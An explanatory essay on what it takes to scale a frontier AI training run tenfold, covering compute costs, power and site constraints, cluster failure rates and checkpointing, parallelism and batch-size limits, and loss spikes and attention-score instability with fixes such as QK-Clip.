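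The team estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). Hardware made up 47–67% of the cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff share is the least certain because it relies on general salary data and guesses about how much time each listed contributor spent. The highest staff share, 49%, was for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 people. Excluding equity lowers the staff share to between a fifth and a third. The staff share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

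The newer trends are steeper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. Compute grows tenfold in about 17 months (1.43 years), so the cost grows about sixfold in that time (3.5^1.43 ≈ 6).

At the older rate of cost growth, 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost by about 4 (3.5 if compute grows fivefold a year, 4.3 if it grows fourfold). Comparing individual models suggests a figure closer to 6. Epoch AI puts the amortised cost of GPT-3 at $2 million and that of Grok 4 at $500 million, both in 2023 dollars. Grok 4 therefore cost 250 times as much for about 1,600 times the compute, which is 5.6 times as much per tenfold increase.

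The cost multiple is below ten because chips became cheaper between models. 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $650 million at GPT-3's cost per operation, $190 million at GPT-4's, and $100 million at Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Over 17 months, that makes each operation 1.77 times cheaper, so ten times the compute costs 5.6 times as much (10 / 1.77).

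None of this helps a company that has just finished a run of 10^26 and wants to begin one of 10^27 next month. It needs ten times the chip-hours, on the same chips at the same prices, so it pays ten times as much. It might get a volume discount, or its own demand might push the price up. The factor of six describes companies that took a tenfold step over 17 months, and they had to wait to get that smaller increase in cost.

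Waiting also benefits buyers more than renters. By Nesov's figures, a Blackwell cluster costs about half as much to build per operation as an H100 cluster. But the two chips rent for roughly the same price per operation, so in 2026 the saving has gone to the chips' owners rather than to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent.

### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Past tenfold increases in training compute came from using more chips, running them for longer and making them faster. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the number of chips, or 48% when it looks only at the five largest models of each period. Longer runs account for about a third, and faster chips for roughly a quarter. These shares are on a logarithmic scale, so a typical tenfold step meant about 2.5 times as many chips, each 1.9 times as fast, running 2.1 times as long. Utilisation also rose by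 perhaps 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable data, and Epoch AI left utilisation out of the split.

Longer runs are the source that is about to dry up. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting L years earlier gives it L years of computing, but it has to use the chips and methods of the day it starts. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to L x e^(-gL), which is largest at L = 1/g. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold:

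g = ln(3 x 1.35) ≈ 1.40, so L ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

A company whose training run exceeds this limit would have done better to start later. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 6 to 14 months, and the limit loosens if a company can add new chips during the run. On the current trend, training times reach the limit around May 2027. If runs then stop getting longer and everything else keeps growing at the same pace, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17.

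The example company could still lengthen its run from 100 days to 8.6 months, which would cut the number of H100s needed for 10^27 FLOP from 290,000 to about 111,000. The rental bill would not fall, because the run would use the same number of chip-hours.

### Whether money is the limit

By the test set out earlier, capital is necessary for the tenfold step. A startup or a university could not afford a run of 10^27 FLOP, but for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most likely to attempt one, it is an ordinary budget item. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The run would take 4 or 5% of that, and a similar share of Anthropic's spending, which was close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter.

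In 2024, Dario Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years, according to Cottier and colleagues. The most expensive 2024 model in Epoch AI's table is Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million. Grok 3, which xAI trained mostly in 2024, would have cost about $460 million at Grok 4's price per operation. There is almost no public record after that. Using the same database, Poleg finds in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* that by July 2026 the cost of a frontier run had grown only about tenfold since GPT-4, to something like half a billion dollars, a twentieth of the $10 billion forecast.

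Some of that gap may come from secrecy, since developers publish little and Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models. Some of it comes from whether one counts the cost of building a cluster or of a single training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, like the one used for Grok 3, cost $4 billion to $5 billion to build, and the site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. By that measure, Amodei was close, or even too cautious. But a single run uses up only a small part of a cluster's value. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that those models cost under $250 million each to train.

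Companies got the money, but as far as outsiders can tell, their largest training runs did not grow to match it. This weakens the view that capital has been the main constraint. The budget does have to cover all of a company's compute, and a large run competes with experiments and paying customers for the same chips. When a laboratory cannot serve all its customers, the cost of a run includes the lost sales. But the company is then choosing how to use capital it already has.

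Power also seems to be a small part of the cost but a large part of the schedule. OpenAI's data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that power per H100, the 10^27 run needs about 325 megawatts, and at New Carlisle's it needs about 455. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues estimated that Gemini Ultra had needed 35 megawatts, and a simple extrapolation showed AI supercomputers reaching a gigawatt by 2029. New Carlisle has already passed a gigawatt. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has replaced it as the largest known site, and Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough to complete 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks.

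But a site of that size takes about two years to build, so a company that did not plan for one in 2024 has to rent somebody else's. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. A hundred days of that contract would cost up to $4.1 billion. This is probably well above the market rate, even allowing for the extra capacity, and Epoch AI also suspects so. Paying more can therefore get a company computing capacity sooner, at least when someone else has already built the site.

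The shortage also doesn't affect everyone equally. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. By December, brokers were telling The Information that some AI startups seemed to have rented more capacity than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

The next step, to 10^28 FLOP, would cost $16 billion to $26 billion at current rental prices, up to half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. If the factor of six holds, the cost will fall to about $11 billion to $16 billion by the spring of 2028. Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, could already do the run in a little over six months, but the laboratory couldn't use it for anything else during that time.

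Within a few years, the leading laboratories could also run out of room to increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. From then on, sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling world spending on AI chips and data centers every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product.

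The companies paying for the build-out are also running out of spare cash. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 estimate that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Lenders and investors would then have to fund any further growth in spending. An August study of Anthropic on the same page still concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But laboratories have been paying more for their main input while charging less for what they sell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while AI token prices fell.

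According to Nesov, the raw speed of training systems grew 3.55-fold a year from GPT-4's cluster to the one at Abilene, and their cost grew 2.35-fold a year. Continuing that pace would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which he thinks nobody will build unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops growing, training systems will get faster only as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take nearly seven years instead of 22 months.

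Readers of the essay mainly disputed the size of the slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink in a weaker market, which could cut the cost of a data center by 30 to 60%. Nesov replied that such a cut happens only once and would take less than three years off the 22 needed to repeat the growth of 2022 to 2028. Another commenter based an estimate on chip production instead of budgets. If production grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about five years.

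The evidence since then is mixed. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, while Nesov's system for 2028 would need about 15 million. Single sites are already falling behind the old pace, although a company could combine several for one training run. Revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic's annual rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Growth like that could pay for the $140 billion system, but it would have to continue for several more years to pay for the next one.

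## Running on ten times as many chips

If the example company secures its 290,000 H100s, it then has to make them all work as one machine. In the usual synchronous method, the chips wait for one another at every update, so a single broken chip can stop the whole run. A cluster ten times larger breaks about ten times as often. Engineers also have to split the work into smaller pieces and move more data between them. These problems are the strongest evidence for the view that large-scale training is mainly an engineering problem.

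### How often a large cluster breaks

Meta published a detailed record of one large run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most of them in the GPUs and their memory. If chips fail independently, the time between interruptions falls in proportion to their number:

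- 54 x 24 hours / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours on 16,384 chips
- 3.1 hours x 16,384 ≈ 50,700 chip-hours per interruption
- 50,700 / 29,000 ≈ 1.7 hours for the run of 10^26
- 50,700 / 290,000 ≈ 0.17 hours, or about 10 minutes, for the run of 10^27

At this rate a single chip causes an interruption only once in 5.8 years. The trouble comes from having so many of them.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked the rule on two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. It held well for jobs of 32 to about 4,000 GPUs, and extending it to 131,072 GPUs gives a failure every 14 minutes. But on one cluster, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year, as a driver bug and then some bad network links came and went. The failures were also not fully independent,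 because 40 "lemon" servers, less than 2% of either cluster, kept crashing jobs. Removing them cut the share of jobs on 512 or more GPUs that failed from 14% to 4%.

A company therefore has some control over its failure rate, and Meta has brought its own down. An early point of comparison is OPT-175B. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), that run had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on only 992 A100s. A much later one comes from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, who report on a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. Converted to the same unit, with eight GPUs per server, the reports compare as follows:

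| Run or cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Time between them at 29,000 chips | At 290,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 23 or more | 17 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| Meta research cluster 1 | 6.5 | 1.0 hour | 6 minutes |
| Meta research cluster 2 | 2.3 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 2.9 hours | 17 minutes |

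This comparison is rough because the definitions of an interruption differ. But the newest rate is about a tenth of OPT's, so better reliability has already offset one tenfold increase in chips.

The failure rate per GPU may not stay the same on a bigger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, whereas the per-GPU rate from their own 32,000-GPU job would imply one every 50 minutes. A planner should probably plan for the worse figure, at least while a cluster is new.

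### What each failure costs

To avoid starting again from the beginning, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to continue. After a failure, the chips load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Frequent saves take up time, and infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. The classic formula for the best compromise, which Kokolis and colleagues credit to Young and Daly, is:

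best interval ≈ √(2 x save time x time between failures)

At that interval the run loses as much time to saving as to repeated work, and the two together come to √(2 x save time / time between failures). With saves of 30 seconds:

- 29,000 chips: a save every 10 minutes, 10% of the time lost
- 290,000 chips: a save every 3.2 minutes, 31% of the time lost

Thirty seconds is a reasonable assumption. A model with 2 trillion stored parameters has about 4 terabytes of weights, and the usual training method keeps another 24 terabytes or so of running averages. Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain 2 terabytes a second, so writing all 28 terabytes would take 14 seconds if nothing else slowed it down.

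Restarts lose more time. Staff or software must notice the failure, find and replace the broken machine, reconnect all the chips and load the checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues measured up to 10 minutes for this on 98,000 GPUs, after a lot of work to make it faster. If a restart takes 10 minutes at both of the example's cluster sizes and nothing else breaks in the meantime, the smaller cluster spends 82% of its time on useful training and the larger one 35%.

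So the 290,000 chips do as much work as 103,000 that never fail, which is only 4.3 times the output of the smaller cluster. Buying another 290,000 would raise that to only about 112,000, because more chips also mean more failures. That estimate uses the same formula, which is rough when losses are this high. This is the clearest case in which money cannot replace engineering. If the problem were low utilisation instead, even as low as 10%, the company could still finish the run by buying more chips.

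### Saving faster and restarting less

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has largely removed the first of these losses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint at every update and slows training by less than 0.9%. It keeps the copies inside the cluster, on machines unlikely to fail with the originals, so a restart doesn't have to wait for remote storage. If an update takes 20 seconds, as it did in Meta's large test, a failure destroys 10 seconds of work on average. On 290,000 chips, the loss would fall from 31% to about 2.5%.

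The same system keeps spare machines running, with their software already started and tests completed, so they can take over at once. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this made recovery up to 11 times faster than rescheduling the whole job. Google does something similar with its own chips, called TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes how optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips in any combination, so a spare block can replace a broken one anywhere in the machine. When an Ironwood supercomputer runs four jobs of 32 blocks each, 16 blocks remain as spares, which holds one-ninth of its capacity in reserve.

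Finding the broken machine can take longer than replacing it. When a fault produces an error message, ByteDance's engineers usually detect it within about a minute and locate it within 2 to 15. But in more than 10% of incidents, the job hangs or slows down without a clear signal, and one such hang took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. The company now removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of looking for the faulty one. Mistakes in the engineers' own code also cause failures, including 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's larger jobs in one month. Deliberate restarts, mostly to install faster code or try new settings, made up 17% of all incidents.

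ByteDance used these methods to keep a job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time over three months. This is excellent, but the job was a third the size of the smaller run in the example.

Meta found that at 100,000 GPUs, a full restart takes too long even when each step works well. Just setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 with 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues count 10 minutes of recovery out of every 18, which leaves 44% of the time for training. To avoid restarting everything, they divide the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group goes offline while the other 11 keep training.

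A returning group copies the current parameters from a healthy group while the others compute the next update, which would normally leave it always one update behind. To avoid this, it takes part in that update with a contribution of zero. All groups add up the contributions and apply the same total, so the returning group ends up with the same parameters as the rest.

Meta tested this once, briefly, on 98,000 H100s. Losing and restoring one group stopped the whole cluster for about three minutes in total. With a failure every 18 minutes, that means 8 minutes with all groups, 7 minutes with 11 of 12, and 3 minutes of nothing:

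(8 + 7 x 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The team expects the initial stop to be about half as long once it fixes two problems. A software bug added 45 seconds, and a device that smooths the cluster's power consumption added another 45. Meta needs the device because tens of thousands of chips pausing together can change the load on the grid by tens of megawatts.

By the same count, the example company's 290,000 chips would have almost no time to train if every failure required a full restart. If the chips were split into 35 groups of 8,192, with a three-minute stall every 10 minutes, they would be productive about 70% of the time, or about 83% with the shorter stall. This method works at that scale, but another tenfold increase in chips would need a better one.

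Much of this has to work the first time, because nobody keeps 100,000 GPUs free for testing. Meta's engineers simulated the cluster on ordinary processors, skipping the arithmetic. They found that the groups needed 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real machines arrived.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar system at Google, which drops the failed slice of a cluster and continues at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delays training by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more. Google reports that 93% of training time was productive for that model, which was trained on several pods of 8,960 chips each, compared with 97% for the first Gemini at a smaller scale.

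These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each company measured its own method on its own machines. *FailBench* (2026) notes that no earlier published study had compared such methods on the same cluster with the same failures.

### Errors that nobody notices

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. Synchronous training spreads these errors because every chip applies the same combined update, and a single chip's wrong numbers can corrupt that update.

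Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, one every nine days. Google expected one every week or two in its report on the first *Gemini* models (2023). At Llama 3's rate per chip, a cluster of 290,000 would have one every 12 hours. Training itself may make the problem worse, because the heavy load can bring out defects that a chip's factory tests missed (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026).

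These errors are rarer than crashes, but they can take far longer to track down. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical faults. Engineers traced them to seven machines in investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. ByteDance needed over eight hours of stress tests to find one set of faulty GPUs. If finding the cause takes half a day and a new error occurs every 12 hours, the team never catches up.

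Engineers can detect faulty chips by making training exactly repeatable. Two healthy machines that process the same data in the same order should then produce results identical to the last bit, so any difference indicates a fault. This sacrifices some speed, because the fastest routines don't always add numbers in the same order. Meta turns those routines off and runs the check on single servers. Google built its whole system to be repeatable, and by Gemini 2.5 it had also automated much of the search for faults, which used to take many hours. Without this check, a team may mistake a bad chip for a problem with the learning itself.

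Kokolis and colleagues write that silent corruption rarely led to complaints on their clusters. But most jobs there were small, and a fault that affects one machine in thousands mainly threatens jobs that use all of them.

### Four ways to divide the work

Even with no failures, 290,000 chips need something to do at every moment. Companies combine four ways of dividing the calculation:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of each batch of text. The groups combine their results once per update.
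- **Tensor parallelism** splits each matrix multiplication between chips. They have to exchange partial results after every one or two multiplications, so companies mostly use it inside a server, where the connections are fastest.
- **Pipeline parallelism** places successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass their results along as on an assembly line.
- **Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models. It spreads the experts over different chips and sends each token to the ones it needs.

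For most of its training, Llama 3.1 405B used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism. Multiplying these gives the 16,384 chips.

Increasing any of the three numbers has a drawback. More tensor parallelism means sending data over slower connections outside the server. It also makes each chip's matrices smaller, which can leave the chip idle while it fetches data. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so this happens with square matrices that have fewer than about 900 rows.

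A longer pipeline has more stages that stand idle while it fills and empties. With P stages, and the batch cut into m pieces, the idle share in a simple schedule is:

(P - 1) / (P - 1 + m)

In a pipeline with 16 stages, chips are idle 48% of the time if the batch is split into 16 pieces, and 19% if it is split into 64. Better schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time, but they still need many pieces, and each piece has to be large enough to keep a chip busy.

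The remaining way to use more chips is to run more copies of the model. The team then has to enlarge the batch or give each copy a smaller share of it. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy's share halved. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is a sample of text, and the update calculated from it is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. A larger sample gives a better estimate. Once the estimate is good, though, more text hardly improves it. The critical batch size marks roughly where this happens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation from earlier work at OpenAI:

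progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update makes half the greatest possible progress. Doubling the batch from there doubles the computation per update but increases the progress by only a third, and using ten times the batch less than doubles the progress.

A better model can use a larger batch, because its remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, which makes it grow roughly as compute^(1/6). Ten times as much compute therefore allows a batch about 1.5 times as large. The run has about 3.2 times as many tokens, so it needs 2.2 times as many updates in the same 100 days. The updates must run one after another, and each chip has less than half as much work per update.

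Adding chips shortens an update only while each chip's share of the work is large enough to keep it busy. Below that size, moving data takes longer than calculating with it, so no company can divide a run indefinitely.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best combination of the four methods at each size of run. They allowed three months per run and assumed chips that never fail. With H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when a run reaches about 2 x 10^28 FLOP for ordinary (dense) models, or 7 x 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. A run of 10^27 FLOP is well below both thresholds, and a run of 10^28 is still below them, but by a smaller margin.

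They also found an absolute limit, which comes from latency, the minimum delay before a chip can pass on a result. Take a model with N parameters, 20 tokens per parameter and a batch of B tokens. It needs 20N/B updates. In each one the calculation passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with two multiplications each way, so an update can't be shorter than 4 x layers x latency. Fitting all the updates into the training time gives:

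N ≤ training time x B / (80 x layers x latency)

In a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 360 trillion parameters and takes about 2 x 10^31 FLOP to train. Adding chips would not raise this limit. The example company is far from it: if it trains on 105 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, it has 1.3 seconds for each update, about 300 times the minimum.

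The lower threshold, where utilisation starts to fall, is much less certain. In the simplified formula it varies with the square of the batch size, so it depends heavily on what is assumed about batches. If the critical batch size grows as compute^0.33, as researchers at DeepSeek reported, the simulated threshold is 3 x 10^33 instead of 2 x 10^28. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* repeats the calculation with a newer measurement, in which the critical batch size grows as tokens^0.47, and gets 3 x 10^30. Better connections between chips would raise the threshold by at most about two orders of magnitude.

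So the distance to this limit depends mostly on how large batches can get before they become wasteful, which the public literature has not settled. At the speed reported for Meta's test, a 20-second update on 98,000 GPUs takes about 9 x 10^20 operations. For a dense model of 2 to 5 trillion parameters, that means a batch of roughly 30 to 75 million tokens, around ten times what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. Meta is unlikely to design a cluster around batches it expects to be wasteful, which hints that batches this large are useful. But the test was short, and its report doesn't show how well a model of that size learns from them.

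### How much of the chips' speed is left

The published utilisation figures do not fall steadily as clusters grow:

| Run | Chips | Utilisation while training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 43% |
| ByteDance's MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long passages | 16,384 | 38% |
| Meta's test of independent groups | 98,000 | about 45% |

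The MegaScale figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The last figure assumes that Meta used 16-bit arithmetic, in which case its 450 trillion operations a second per GPU would be 45% of the H100's maximum. The rows cover different models and chips, so their order means little, but communication clearly had not become a serious obstacle at 98,000 chips.

These figures leave out the time lost to failures. Llama 3's training run was productive more than 90% of the time, so its overall utilisation was at least 37%. Meta's larger cluster would reach 36% with independent groups and 20% with full restarts. The new recovery method would therefore keep overall utilisation nearly level while the cluster grew sixfold.

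The example's 100 days assumed 40% utilization overall. With 45% utilization while training and 70% productive time, the run of 10^27 operations would take 128 days. With the shorter stall, it would take 106 days. With full restarts, it would take about 250 days even by the lower count, and by Meta's own count it would make almost no progress.

Poor utilisation can also start at a much smaller size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers with about 500 B200 chips in total. Going from 16 servers to 60 cut the training speed from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second, evidently per chip, until the engineers changed how they divided the model. Fixing one mismatch between number formats made training 14% faster. A company that hasn't found such faults at 500 chips will lose more computing time to them at 290,000.

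The best-known example of low utilisation is xAI. Midha, the investor in the Latent Space interview, put its utilisation at possibly under 10%. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short personal summary of reporting by The Information, gives about 11% for roughly 500,000 GPUs, compared with about 40% at other laboratories. It attributes the low figure to intermittent training and slow synchronisation over the network, and adds that some teams reran finished tests to make their usage look better. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* also mentions the 500,000 GPUs, and notes that researchers often use chips in bursts, then leave them less busy while they study the results.

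The 11% figure is plausible for xAI's whole fleet, but it is poor evidence about any single run. A company would also average 11% if its jobs reached 40% while running but its chips had a job only 28% of the time. That company would need better scheduling or more experiments ready to run, and its engineers may be able to train on 100,000 chips at once. The comparison with 40% elsewhere is also doubtful, because published figures near 40% usually describe a run in progress rather than a fleet. Midha is right that idle chips are an opportunity, but the figure does not show that large clusters are inherently inefficient.

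### Several sites, and changes to the learning method

Companies can also spread one run over several sites when no single site has enough power or chips. Data parallelism suits this best, since the copies of the model exchange results only once per update. Meta put its 12 groups in four neighbouring buildings, where a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, and later Gemini 2.5. In both cases the sites stayed synchronized, which required a fast network between them but left the method of learning unchanged.

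Most of the remedies so far count as engineering by the definitions used here. Checkpoints, spare machines, health checks and repeatable arithmetic all come from older work on large computers. They are hard to build at this size, but after a recovery, training continues as if nothing had happened.

Continuing to train without the failed group is a borderline case because it affects learning. For a while, each update uses less data than planned and is therefore noisier. Salpekar and colleagues tested whether this harms the model. On 256 GPUs, they trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens and repeatedly removed groups, sometimes three at once for thousands of updates. The loss fluctuated more, then returned to the level of an undisturbed run. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy groups smoothed out the fluctuations.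 The change to learning was small and cheap to test, but the team tested it at only a tiny fraction of the intended size.

Other proposals go further and change the training method itself. *MeCeFO* (2025) changes the optimisation so that training can continue through failures with less spare memory and computing power, but with less exact calculations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, doesn't require all copies of the model to stay in step. Each of eight groups trains its own copy and exchanges results with the others only occasionally. This takes about a hundredth of the bandwidth, so ordinary connections between distant sites could be enough.

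To test it, the researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. At that rate, a chip fails every 26 seconds on average, too often for a full restart ever to finish. The system stayed productive 88% of the time. The resulting model did as well on text and image tasks as one trained the normal way without failures, even though groups sometimes came back with outdated parameters.

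This is a new learning method, and a model may not learn well with it even if it is built well. The company could finish a 10^27 FLOP run without it, using the methods that Meta and Google have already tried. It would be much more attractive for a 10^28 FLOP run, or for a run over distant sites. But the model in the failure test had 5 billion parameters, and one suited to 10^27 FLOP would have about 300 times as many. Finding out whether the two methods still perform equally at that size will take research.

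## Keeping learning stable, and which methods must change with size

A cluster can run without a fault and still produce a bad model, because the loss can rise suddenly during training. Many of these spikes pass within a few hundred updates. If the loss stays high, the run has diverged, and the team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change something before trying again.

Google had this trouble with PaLM in 2022. Its report describes about 20 loss spikes in the training of the largest version, which had 540 billion parameters. They came at irregular intervals, sometimes late in training, and the smaller versions had none. The run was too expensive for the team to look for a proper fix, so they went back to a checkpoint about 100 updates before each spike, skipped 200 to 500 batches of text and resumed training. The text alone apparently didn't cause the spikes, since the same batches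 caused none when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint.

Meta's engineers kept and published a logbook of OPT-175B's training. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from a checkpoint that still looked healthy. They did this so often that the learning rate followed a jagged path instead of the smooth decline they had planned. They also tightened the limit on how much one batch could change the model. At one point they tried a simpler update method, but switched back because training made so little progress.

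Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes little time when it works. At 20 seconds an update, repeating 100 updates takes 33 minutes, so 20 such repeats would take about 11 hours of a 100-day run. A run loses much more time if it keeps diverging whatever the team tries. Larger models are more prone to this, and researchers now understand the reasons fairly well.

### Signals that vanish or explode

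A model passes each token through a stack of layers, often around 100. If every layer made the signal 10% larger, it would be nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 layers. If every layer made it 10% smaller, about 1/38,000 would be left. The backward calculation, which determines how to change each parameter, passes through the same layers, so the changes it computes for the early parameters would also become far too large or too small.

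Until 2015 this kept networks shallow. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft showed that year that a plain image network with 56 layers made more errors on its own training data than one with 20. Their remedy, the residual connection, is now in practically every large model:

output = input + layer(input)

Each layer adds a correction to a running sum instead of replacing what came before. During training, the error signal can pass backward straight through these additions, so it still reaches the first layers at a useful strength.

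But the layers' contributions to the running sum tend to point in similar directions, so the sum grows and each later layer changes it proportionally less. If 100 layers made equal contributions in the same direction, the last would change the total by about 1%. A deeper model therefore gets less from its extra layers than it should.

Recent open models therefore change the residual connection. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which layers can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a design that splits the running sum into four branches and adds a gate that controls how much each layer reads from them. The team trained two models that differed only in the gate and found that it contributed a lot to stability.

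### Attention scores that run away

Attention is the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for every earlier token. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials, so a token that scores 10 points above another gets about 22,000 times its weight.

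To focus sharply on one token, the model needs large differences between scores, and it gets them by making queries and keys longer. Nothing in the formula limits this growth. Once one token takes nearly all the weight, the others no longer contribute to learning. Rounding errors also become serious when scores are large. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers just below 1,000 are 4 apart, and a difference of 4 between two scores changes their relative weight 55-fold.

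The standard fix, query-key normalisation, rescales every query and key to a controlled length before comparing them. It has little effect on a small model's loss, so teams can easily leave it out of a recipe they haven't yet tried at full size.

Moonshot AI could not use this normalisation for Kimi K2, because the model stores its keys in compressed form to save memory when it serves users and never writes out the full keys that the normalisation needs. The company had also chosen a new optimiser, Muon. An optimiser is the rule that turns the backward calculation into changes to the parameters. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the change so that it acts about equally strongly in every direction. A model trained with Muon learns more from each token, but Muon also made exploding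 attention scores more common.

According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the team saw the problem in a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, whose highest scores quickly passed 1,000. Its answer was QK-Clip, which works as follows:

1. After each update, the software looks up the highest score S in every attention head. (A layer has many heads, each with its own queries.)
2. If S is above 100, it calculates g = 100 / S.
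3. It multiplies the parameters that produce that head's queries and keys by √g each.

If a head's score reaches 400, g is 0.25 and the query and key parameters both shrink by half, which brings the score back to 100. Heads below the threshold stay as they are. Where several heads share key parameters, the software leaves those alone and shrinks only the query parameters, by the full factor g.

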